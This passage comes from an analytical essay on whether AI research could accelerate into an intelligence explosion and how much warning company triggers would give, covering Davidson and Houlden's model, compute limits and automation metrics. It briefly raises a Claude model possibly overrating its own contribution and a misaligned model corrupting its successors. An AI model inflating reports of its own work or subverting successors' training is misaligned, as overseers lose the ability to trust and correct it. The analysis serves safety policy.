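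For the initial speed-up they imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Five researchers whom an earlier survey asked about this case expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, that corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software. When the survey asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as having fewer bugs, the combined answers came to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden's own formula gives 15-fold:

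30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

The first factor comes from the number of AI researchers and the second from their speed. The paper's final estimate is lower, ranging from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

The distance to the limits is the most speculative of the three. Davidson and Houlden compare AI with human learning, which takes about 10^24 computing operations over a lifetime by one estimate, and suppose that the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 to train. AI learning would then have to become 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning. It could improve further still, because people spend little of their lives on relevant study and their brains are made of slow cells. Davidson and Houlden allow for 6 to 16 tenfold improvements after full automation, each of which would take about a year at recent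 rates.

From many simulated runs they get these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is about what separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, or GPT-3.5 from OpenAI's o3.

A rough calculation helps explain the one-year figures. If hardware is fixed and software accounted for half of past progress, fitting three years of overall progress into one year requires six years' worth of software progress, so software must average six times its old pace. Davidson and Houlden treat each doubling within their range for the initial speed-up as equally likely, which gives a 60% chance that the speed-up exceeds six. Ten years of progress requires software to average twenty times its old pace, and the chance that the initial speed-up exceeds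 twenty is 17%. The full simulation gives 57% and 18% before rounding. Over one year, the results therefore depend almost entirely on the assumed initial speed-up, and the runs in which the loop accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows down.

The feedback matters more in short bursts. At a constant pace, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be about 21%, compared with 41% in the simulation, and ten years' progress in that time would be impossible. Anthropic's suspected delay in recognising its threshold was also about four months. However, the simulated bursts begin at full automation, and AI would probably have doubled the pace of progress before then, so the warning time should be longer than the burst.

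By the same numbers, a company could automate all of its research without immediately meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator, which requires a fivefold increase in the overall pace of progress. In the median case, full automation makes software progress eight times as fast. If hardware keeps growing at its old rate, the overall pace is (8 + 1) / 2 = 4.5 times the old one. The company would then have to rely on the leading indicator.

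Davidson and Houlden warn against trusting their model's exact numbers or taking more than one significant figure seriously. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation with "massive uncertainties" in every parameter. They do consider the rough scale meaningful. Averaged over a year, progress could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but thirty times would take a new paradigm.

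### Experiments need computing power

Testing an idea in AI usually means training a model, which requires chips. The estimates of r come from years in which researchers' computing power kept growing. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in those estimates may have come from the added hardware, and that part would eventually stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software makes experiments need less computing power. If someone found a way to train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. And with abundant labour, AI could check each experiment for bugs beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Eth and Davidson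 accept that workarounds like these would be slower than having more chips, which is partly why they lower their estimate of r.

Davidson and Houlden add that the most valuable experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers today can't do many more of these experiments than they could before. If progress continued anyway, holding hardware fixed should slow it less than one might expect.

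Their model can show how much rides on this. With λ and β unchanged, r stays above 1 only if labour's weight α is above 0.25 / 0.6, or about 0.42. Economists often estimate such a weight from spending. A laboratory that spent a third of its research budget on people and two thirds on computing would have an α of 1/3, and r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8. In itself this makes little difference at first, because the growth rate would then change with S^−0.05 instead of S^0.05. The larger effect is on the initial speed-up, which their formula would put at about 6 instead of 15:

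30^0.2 × 30^0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 3.1 ≈ 6

That is just enough for three years of progress in one year.

The formula may also have the wrong form. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, so additional labour always helps, though by less and less. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed computing power caps research output, however many AI researchers there are. With equal weights at the start, an elasticity of 0.8 would cap output at 16 times its original level, and an elasticity of 0.5 would cap it at twice that level. In the second case, software progress could at most double its pace, and overall progress would reach (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 times its old rate. Full automation would then fall short of even Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress, at least until better software reduced the computing power that experiments need.

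The evidence on how far labour can replace computing power is weak. *AI 2027* reports interviews with researchers, who thought they would make 40% slower progress with a tenth of the computing power. An even split between labour and computing power would imply 68% slower progress, so their answers suggest that computing power matters less than Davidson and Houlden assume. *AI 2027* derives a 21-fold initial speed-up from these answers. But the interviews concerned a single tenfold cut. If labour grows 900-fold on the same chips, each unit of labour gets a 900th of the computing power. That is nearly three successive tenfold cuts, and no laboratory has ever worked under such conditions.

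### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

A related objection, which became prominent in 2026, is that some algorithms help a lot in large training runs but hardly at all in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model is active at a time. Suppose it makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large runs 4 times as efficient. If researchers discover it early and then scale up their training runs a thousandfold, it will look like a fourfold improvement. On fixed hardware they would have gained only 10%, so estimates of r based on the fourfold figure would be too high.

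Davidson agrees that this lowers r but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress from one model to the next, and computing power doesn't grow much in between. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and its successor with three times as many. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the successor, so the new methods appear about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they would be 2.5 times as efficient.

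How much that correction matters depends on the starting value of r. In logarithms, a 2.5-fold gain is about three quarters of a 3.3-fold one, so an unadjusted r of 1.2 would drop to about 0.9. But Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes a much larger correction for nearly the same problem, which cut r from 3 to 1.7. If the smaller correction is right, their median should rise to about 1.6. The gains in this example are invented, so it shows only that r is sensitive to how progress is measured. Companies know how they measure their own progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

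### Training runs take months

Even if AI researchers find improvements within days, a company may have to wait months for a new training run before it benefits from them. If every generation of models took that long, doubling times couldn't keep getting shorter.

Eth and Davidson answer that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company can finish the next run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. It can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for example through further fine-tuning or better tools. They conclude that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

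Davidson and Houlden tested a variant of their model in which the length of a training run has to halve each time the pace of software progress doubles. Each halving uses up one doubling of software, so doubling the pace takes six doublings of software instead of the five they had roughly estimated. This hardly changes the model's estimate of the chance of three years' progress in one year.

The variant assumes that training can become shorter smoothly and without limit, which works better for a year than for four months. If the first automated researchers start with two- or three-month training runs, four months leaves time for one or two full generations, which would have to contain as much progress as the period from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. Progress that fast is possible, since companies have made large gains between training runs, but the 40% figure depends more on the assumption about shorter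 training than the 60% figure does.

People could slow the loop as well. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand new developments, check their safety or assess the legal risk. Eth and Davidson think progress might instead alternate between speeding up and slowing down, as people put up barriers when AI seems to be moving too fast and remove them when it seems too slow. They compare this to the restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

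### Ideas get harder to find

The models already account for each improvement being harder to find than the last, because r includes diminishing returns. A stronger objection is that r itself could fall quickly after full automation, because the past average comes from a period when easy progress was plentiful.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. They acknowledge that this could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if large gains require enormous experiments, or hold up until software has almost reached the limit.

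There is little historical evidence about improvements as large as those they consider. Training a model as good as GPT-2 became about 100 times cheaper in three years, and Epoch hasn't found much larger gains over any period. The median in their model allows for eleven tenfold improvements, compared with the two seen for GPT-2. The case for that much improvement rests mainly on the comparison with human learning, and estimates of how many operations the brain performs are themselves highly uncertain.

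Eth and Davidson think r is more likely to be above 1 if full automation comes soon, because people will have used up less of the easy progress by then. That holds as long as progress isn't very fast in the run-up to automation. If weaker AI has already sped up research tenfold, it will have used up many of the easy improvements, even if full automation comes soon.

### Thin data

The best evidence for r is old and indirect, because it comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2022, a different kind of AI from the language models that would do the research. Counting researchers is also a crude way to measure effort. The average researcher may have become better or worse, and language models have borrowed ideas from people who wouldn't be counted as working on them. Leaving out this outside effort biases r in a direction that depends on whether it grew faster or slower than the counted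 effort.

The economic models may also extrapolate poorly, because they describe growth of a few percent a year in the number of researchers. After full automation, research labour might grow by several factors of ten within a year or two. Some research steps have to happen in sequence, and extra labour doesn't make an experiment run faster, so a relationship that held for slow growth may no longer hold. Further statistical work on the same records can't resolve this, because they don't cover such fast growth.

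The case for settling this by experiment gained ground in 2026. To estimate how far labour can replace computing power, a laboratory could randomly assign different amounts of computing power to its research teams and measure how much each team improves the software. It could also check how often improvements found in small runs still help in large ones, which would show whether small experiments are a real way around the shortage of computing power. But testing a method at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a handful of companies could afford it, and they have little reason to publish the results.

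*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports an experiment of this type on a small budget. Patel and Han trained many combinations of public model designs and public training data from 2019 to 2025, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

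If that also holds for leading models, it matters for a loop on fixed hardware, because part of the gain from data came from collecting more of the web, which AI researchers couldn't repeat indefinitely. They could filter data better or write new data themselves, but writing it takes computing power that would otherwise go to experiments. Davidson and Houlden give this use of computing power as one reason their assumptions may be too aggressive. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs. If many designs pay off only at scale, as in Davidson's example, an experiment this small will underestimate the contribution of better models.

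### How much progress comes from algorithms?

Anthropic released new evidence on algorithmic progress on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, this figure includes training after the first stage. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said more efficient methods let models reach higher capabilities with the same computing power or less.

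Davidson and Houlden assumed that software accounts for half of AI progress. If it accounted for 80%, three years of overall progress would take 3.75 years' worth of software progress instead of six. With their other assumptions unchanged, the chance of making that much software progress within one year would rise from about 60% to about 77% in the constant-pace calculation.

The new figures could also shorten the loop. Davidson and Houlden assumed 10^28 operations for the first fully automated researcher. If 10^26 were enough, AI would already be a hundred times closer to the efficiency of human learning, and about two of the 6 to 16 tenfold improvements would be used up.

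However, they settle less of the central dispute than they seem to, because they concern the size of training runs, and a company can keep these small while using its growing supply of chips for experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Fast algorithmic progress with a growing supply of research chips is consistent with a strong software-only loop, but also with one that would stall as soon as the supply stopped growing.

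backslashN draws a different lesson, which is that international agreements based on monitoring computing power may not hold AI back for long. If developers can reach the frontier with modest training runs, limiting the size of those runs won't do much to slow the loop, though limiting the chips available for experiments still might.

### 2027 or 2040?

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all its people than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For both to happen in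 2027, the step from automated research to AI better than any expert would have to take months.

Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and then project the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Forecast |
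|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in the quality of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the staff's own estimates of researcher uplift | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

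Most of these methods project a trend forward without any further acceleration from automation, so the forecasts for 2027 don't depend on r being above 1, and the objections to the growth models have less force against them. But the methods rely on the same few measurements from one company. The earliest date comes from a model that had just failed a test. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7-fold by November below 4%. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up selects the model's fastest futures, and the model's structure may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues have not reached firm conclusions about where it went wrong. The forecasts move later when they also require the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May.

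The 1.7-fold figure is uncertain too. METR would not be surprised by an overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and nobody credited AI assistance for that. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. That speedup might be the same one-time gain arriving a year later, in which case progress would continue at the new rate but not accelerate further.

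Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long doubted fast timelines, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If algorithms improve mainly because more computing power lets researchers run more and larger experiments, automating the researchers removes only one of the constraints. In 2025 Erdil and Barnett doubted that a software-only explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect it to continue through at least several such gains.

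At the recent rate of growth in effective compute, a tenfold gain is about one year of progress, so Erdil's view allows for a burst that ends early. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a company whose trigger fires a few months late might miss much of that year's progress but then have time to catch up. The company could miss three years of progress in the same delay if Davidson and Houlden are right, and more would follow. Even Erdil's 20% over little more than two years is a substantial chance that companies will need their safeguards soon.

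## How much warning does partial automation give?

AI takes over some research tasks earlier than others, and people's speed on the remaining tasks limits how fast research can go overall. A modest speed-up should therefore appear well before an extreme one, and a company that watches for the modest speed-up can fire its trigger before the extreme one. This is the main argument for expecting triggers on automated AI research to work.

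Gradual automation also means that research can speed up substantially while people still do part of it. In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February risk report had missed this possibility.

### From Amdahl's law to months of warning

Suppose AI does a share f of the research work almost instantly, and the rest takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

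1 / (1 − f)

This gives a speed-up of 2 when AI does half the work, 5 when it does 80%, and 10 when it does 90%. If AI's share of the work starts at 50% and rises by five points a month, the speed-up takes six months to go from 2 to 5 and only two more to reach 10.

These figures are for researcher uplift, and the pace of progress rises by less. The table converts uplift into pace of progress using Cotra's square-root rule, again assuming that computing power contributed half of past progress and keeps growing at its old rate.

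| Month | Share AI does | Researcher uplift | Pace of software progress | Overall pace | Threshold at about this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | OpenAI's High level |
| 5 | 75% | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | Davidson's early warning |
| 7.8 | 89% | 9 | 3 | 2 | Anthropic's doubled pace; Davidson's danger point |
| 9.8 | 99% | 81 | 9 | 5 | OpenAI's fivefold pace |

There is plenty of warning here, but most of it comes before the overall pace of progress has doubled. A company that acted at the High level would have almost eight months before Davidson's danger point. If it waited until the pace had doubled, it would already be at that point, and two months later its progress would be five times as fast as before. Anthropic's suspected delay in recognising its own threshold was about twice as long as those two months.

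The rise of five points a month is an assumption, but a detailed path published in late 2025 comes close to it. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described what would have to happen for Anthropic's forecast of AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners by early 2027 to come true. Greenblatt compressed the *AI 2027* scenario to 60% of its length. In the resulting path, research engineers work 1.3 times as fast in October 2025, 1.8 times in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and 5 times in September. AI can do all research engineering in December and all AI research in February 2027. By Amdahl's law, the engineering speed-ups correspond to automated shares of 23%, 44%, 67% and 80%, so the share rises by an average of 5.5 points a month until it reaches 100% in December. Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast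 only about a 6% chance of coming true.

The amount of warning depends as much on the shape of the path as on its speed. Suppose that the share of the work people still do halves every four months instead of shrinking by a fixed amount. For the first eight months, the two paths stay within about five points of each other, and a company could hardly tell them apart. But progress takes almost 13 months to go from a doubled to a fivefold pace on the halving path, compared with two months on the straight one. Most of the warning time therefore depends on whether the last tasks are harder to automate than the earlier ones, and a company can learn little about that from the early data.

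### Computing power, staff and bad work

The simple law leaves out at least three things that change the warning time. One is that experiments need computing power. The table includes this limit through the square root, and it shortens the warning. Without it, the overall pace would double in month 3.3 and reach five times its old level in month 7.8, a gap of four and a half months instead of the table's two. Scarce computing power delays both events, but it delays the doubling more, and by the time the pace doubles, AI is already doing almost all the work. If labour can't replace computing power beyond some point, though, the fivefold pace may never come, and the warning time would have no limit.

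The law also assumes that people whose tasks AI has taken over can do the remaining ones equally well. Imagine a laboratory with as many engineers as researchers, where AI takes over all the engineering. Research goes twice as fast if all the engineers can choose and interpret experiments, but no faster if none of them can and the researchers were already the bottleneck. In the second case, the gain arrives over the following months, as the company retrains people or hires different ones. A trigger based on pace would then fire late, and progress could continue to speed up without any new model.

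People may also spend the freed time on less important work. Anthropic reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but nobody would have spent four years on it. A commenter on Kwa's post reports testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Measures of activity can therefore rise long before the pace of progress does, which makes false alarms more likely.

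Finally, AI's work can be bad, and people have to check it. If checking takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, the speed-up becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + 0.1f)

With this formula, AI that does 80% of the work speeds it up 3.6-fold instead of 5-fold, and AI that does all of it speeds it up only 10-fold. The pace would then not double until month 9.8, and it could not increase fivefold while people kept checking.

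But people might stop checking the AI's work. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. If AI took over all the checking when it was doing 90% of the work, the speed-up would jump from 5.3 to 10 without any further automation of the research itself. A company in a race could also decide to check less, so this part of the warning time depends on the company choosing to keep checking.

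### How much of the research does AI do now?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its research. The index uses a scale by Epoch that resembles the one for self-driving cars and runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that Claude "leads" about 26% of the work. That figure is for August, when Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

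To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff do these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the second model may well overrate it too.

In February, Claude had led less than 1%. The share has therefore risen by a little over four points a month, not far from the rate in the worked example. But 26% isn't the f of Amdahl's law. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, researchers would get only 1.35 times as much done, whereas Cotra thinks that Anthropic's recent progress may require about tenfold uplift. Much of the gain must come from tasks that Claude doesn't lead. For example, if the tasks it leads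 took no time, those on which it collaborates took a fifth of their old time, and the remaining 10% took as long as ever, the uplift would be

1 / (0.64 × 0.2 + 0.10) ≈ 4.4

This is close to what Anthropic's researchers reported in March. The twelvefold uplift that staff reported later is harder to explain, because it would mean that collaborating with Claude takes people almost no time. Either the staff overestimate their gains, or the categories don't reflect how much time the work used to take.

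OpenAI measures something narrower, which is how often its agents complete a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates rose by a little over three percentage points a month. OpenAI warned that better models may not explain the whole rise, because researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents. The rise understates the models' improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks agents do well.

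The results differ greatly by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Suppose a project needs equal amounts of both, people do whatever the agents fail at, and noticing the failures takes no time. Monitoring would then go almost five times as fast, but the whole project would go only about twice as fast. An average over many tasks can hide this difference, and so can a trigger evaluation that happens to contain the easier type.

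OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If a team with agents is as productive as one without them that has 40% more of its staff left, the agents multiply its labour by

1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7

That is far below what Anthropic's staff report, and below the doubling one might associate with OpenAI's High level. The question was hypothetical, though, and some researchers may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had already cautioned in September that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as measures of agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

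### Could the last tasks fall all at once?

If the tasks people still do depend on a single skill, one model could learn it and remove the whole bottleneck. Anthropic thinks people's main remaining advantage is judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In one AI safety project, people only chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while Claude agents proposed and ran every experiment. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in about a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

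Anthropic estimates that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If people still did that part at their current speed, Amdahl's law would cap the overall speed-up at about 11 times for a 9% share and 20 times for a 5% share. The cap would disappear if a model then learned to set directions as well as people do. Anthropic suggests that AI may lack this skill only for a time, as it did with explaining why a joke is funny.

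So far, models' research judgement seems to have improved in steps. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 had the better suggestion 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did 64% of the time. The test favours the models because it includes only moments when a person chose badly, but the change between the two dates is still informative. A gain of 13 points in five months is fast but not sudden.

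An abrupt change could also come from a new model that is far better than the last at everything. Greenblatt thought this unlikely, because breakthroughs large enough to break the trend in automating software engineering seem to come about once in ten years. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) noted that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. Progress had sped up, but smoothly, with the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024.

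Progress in the spring of 2026 looks less smooth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that the company made one large step with its model Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old rate. The internal models that METR included in its assessment show that progress stayed fast after Mythos, which rules this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fits the same data with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. With so few models, it is hard to choose between this and a steady acceleration.

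A jump in automation does not have to be extreme to eliminate the warning. Suppose a new model raises the share of work that AI does from 80% to 95%. Researcher uplift would rise from 5 to 20, software progress from 2.2 to 4.5 times its old pace, and overall progress from 1.6 to 2.7 times. The company would pass both Anthropic's threshold and Davidson's danger point with a single model, but remain well short of OpenAI's fivefold pace.

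The two routes can also combine. In Greenblatt's path for Anthropic's forecast, engineers are five times as fast in September 2026, but AI still has many gaps in its skills. Those gaps close by December because AI helps to close them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR examined the last few tasks.

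### Davidson's earlier trigger

The obvious remedy is to act on a smaller speed-up. Davidson proposed this in March 2025, with a pause when software progress reaches twice its old pace. He puts the danger point at triple the old pace, which he expects would require AI that can do more than 75% of research tasks. Under the square-root rule, it would require AI that can do 89% of them.

Every two months, companies would measure their software progress, including gains from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. If they saw three years' worth of progress in eighteen months, they would pause at least temporarily, even before they knew whether AI was the cause. Staff surveys and randomised trials, in which only some employees get the new model, would help them find out. Davidson adds that many of the safeguards may be necessary even if AI is not the cause.

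The backup evaluation only has to rule out a large speedup in research, not measure its size. The first version could be easy, and the company would write a harder one whenever a model came close to passing. If a model passed but the company doubted that the model could speed up research much, the company would pause, give the model to a few employees and test their productivity. If the company then went ahead, it would reconsider every month for six months and set a new test that would trigger another pause.

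The safeguards are demanding:

- security that neither a well-resourced state nor the company's own best models can defeat
- alignment, containment and monitoring good enough to keep a misaligned model from corrupting its successors
- an outside organisation that signs off on decisions such as whether to improve capabilities rapidly
- a limit on how fast the company advances, with an exception if a clearly less careful rival would overtake it
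- more than twice as much computing power for AI that works on alignment as for AI that works on capabilities

Davidson calls the last number somewhat arbitrary and is least sure of that measure. He also points out that a model could start to corrupt its successors well before it speeds up research significantly, so this protection should grow with AI's share of the work.

In the worked example, the pace of software progress doubles in the fifth month and triples, reaching the danger point, 7.8 months in. Detecting the doubling immediately would give almost three months' warning. But Davidson's signs appear later because they measure progress over a period that includes slower months. The faster of the two, a year's worth of progress in six months, appears in the middle of the eighth month, about a week before the danger point. The eighteen-month sign appears only after the danger point.

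A company could instead act on a single two-month measurement, with a greater risk of being misled by chance. In the example, the measurement for months 5 and 6 would show double the old pace almost two months before the danger point. When automation moves this fast, Davidson's proposal therefore depends mainly on the evaluation, which can fire as soon as a model has the ability. If the share rose by one point a month instead of five, the pace would take fourteen months to go from double to triple, long enough for his six-month sign to appear.

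### False alarms and late alarms

A company that responds to a false alarm loses some months of development and perhaps its lead, while one whose alarm comes late faces very fast progress without safeguards. If a late alarm is nine times as bad as a false one, the company should act once it thinks there is a one in ten chance that the danger is real. Most people who worry about an intelligence explosion would put the ratio much higher. But a company that has paused twice for nothing may raise its threshold or abandon it, and estimates of the harm from a false alarm should include that risk.

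An alarm that is wrong about the cause of faster progress can still come at a useful time. According to Lorica's summary, METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed more to Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025 than they do now. If Anthropic had paused then because of that progress, critics could have called it a false alarm. But METR tentatively estimates that AI had become the main cause within a year, and the pause would have given Anthropic a head start on its safeguards.

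A slightly lower threshold might not have given much more warning. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, about six weeks before METR estimated roughly 2 times. The two estimates used different models and methods, so the pace may not have risen that quickly. But a company that had set its threshold at 1.5 and relied on published estimates would have had only weeks of extra warning, and the safeguards on Davidson's list would probably take many months.

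A threshold on AI's share of the work could fire much earlier. If Anthropic had set one at 10% of its work led by Claude, it would have fired in about April 2026, assuming the share rose steadily. That is within three months of Claude leading almost none of the work. Such a threshold would produce more false alarms, because a company can automate a lot of work without speeding up its progress much. It would therefore be better for triggering measures that are useful anyway, such as better security and monitoring, than for triggering a halt to development.

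### Would forecasts have fired the trigger in time?

A company can also gain time by acting on expected progress, as Anthropic's policy allows, but how much it gains depends on who makes the forecast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic sped up about twofold, and Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. On these figures, the increase in speed due to AI was two to five times as large as Greenblatt had expected. A trigger that relied on Greenblatt's forecast would not have fired, though the forecast may be less wrong than it looks, because the low end of METR's range is 1.3.

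Others made similar mistakes. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that, by the end of the year, AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. At the time, the best model managed about five hours. Less than two months later, as Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, more than half of the doublings in task length expected for the year. That measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Lifland and colleagues called the speed-up very unexpected and put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

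Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. At Anthropic itself, the share was above 80% in May 2026.

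For a trigger, the leaders' error is the safer one. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in late 2026 or early 2027. If the company had treated this as a prediction of much faster research, its trigger could have fired about a year and a half before METR found that progress had doubled. But the people whose forecasts would have given the most warning also run the companies that would have to pause. In 2025, Anthropic's policy did not require the company to act on its forecast.

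Other evidence suggests the forecasts are now too aggressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. The task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times those in the company data. A trigger based on benchmark trends could therefore fire well before AI can do the corresponding work in a real company.

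Greenblatt's forecasts from late 2025 help reconcile these findings. Greenblatt expected that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take a full working day. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October and, at the recent rate of improvement, would pass 50% in about March 2027, so this forecast looks roughly right, at least for OpenAI. But Greenblatt also expected research engineers to be only about twice as fast by then, and Anthropic's research staff had already reported a fourfold gain in March 2026. The two companies may differ, and the staff may be exaggerating. If neither explains the gap, Greenblatt underestimated how much AI with these abilities would speed up research. A company that forecasts its models' abilities correctly could also underestimate the speedup and fire its trigger too late.

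## Can acceleration be measured while it is happening?

A company that doesn't trust forecasts can look for acceleration in its own records. The earliest evidence, such as test scores and staff surveys, shows what models can do or how much they help researchers. Using it to estimate the pace of progress adds error, but direct measurements of that pace come later.

### Time horizons

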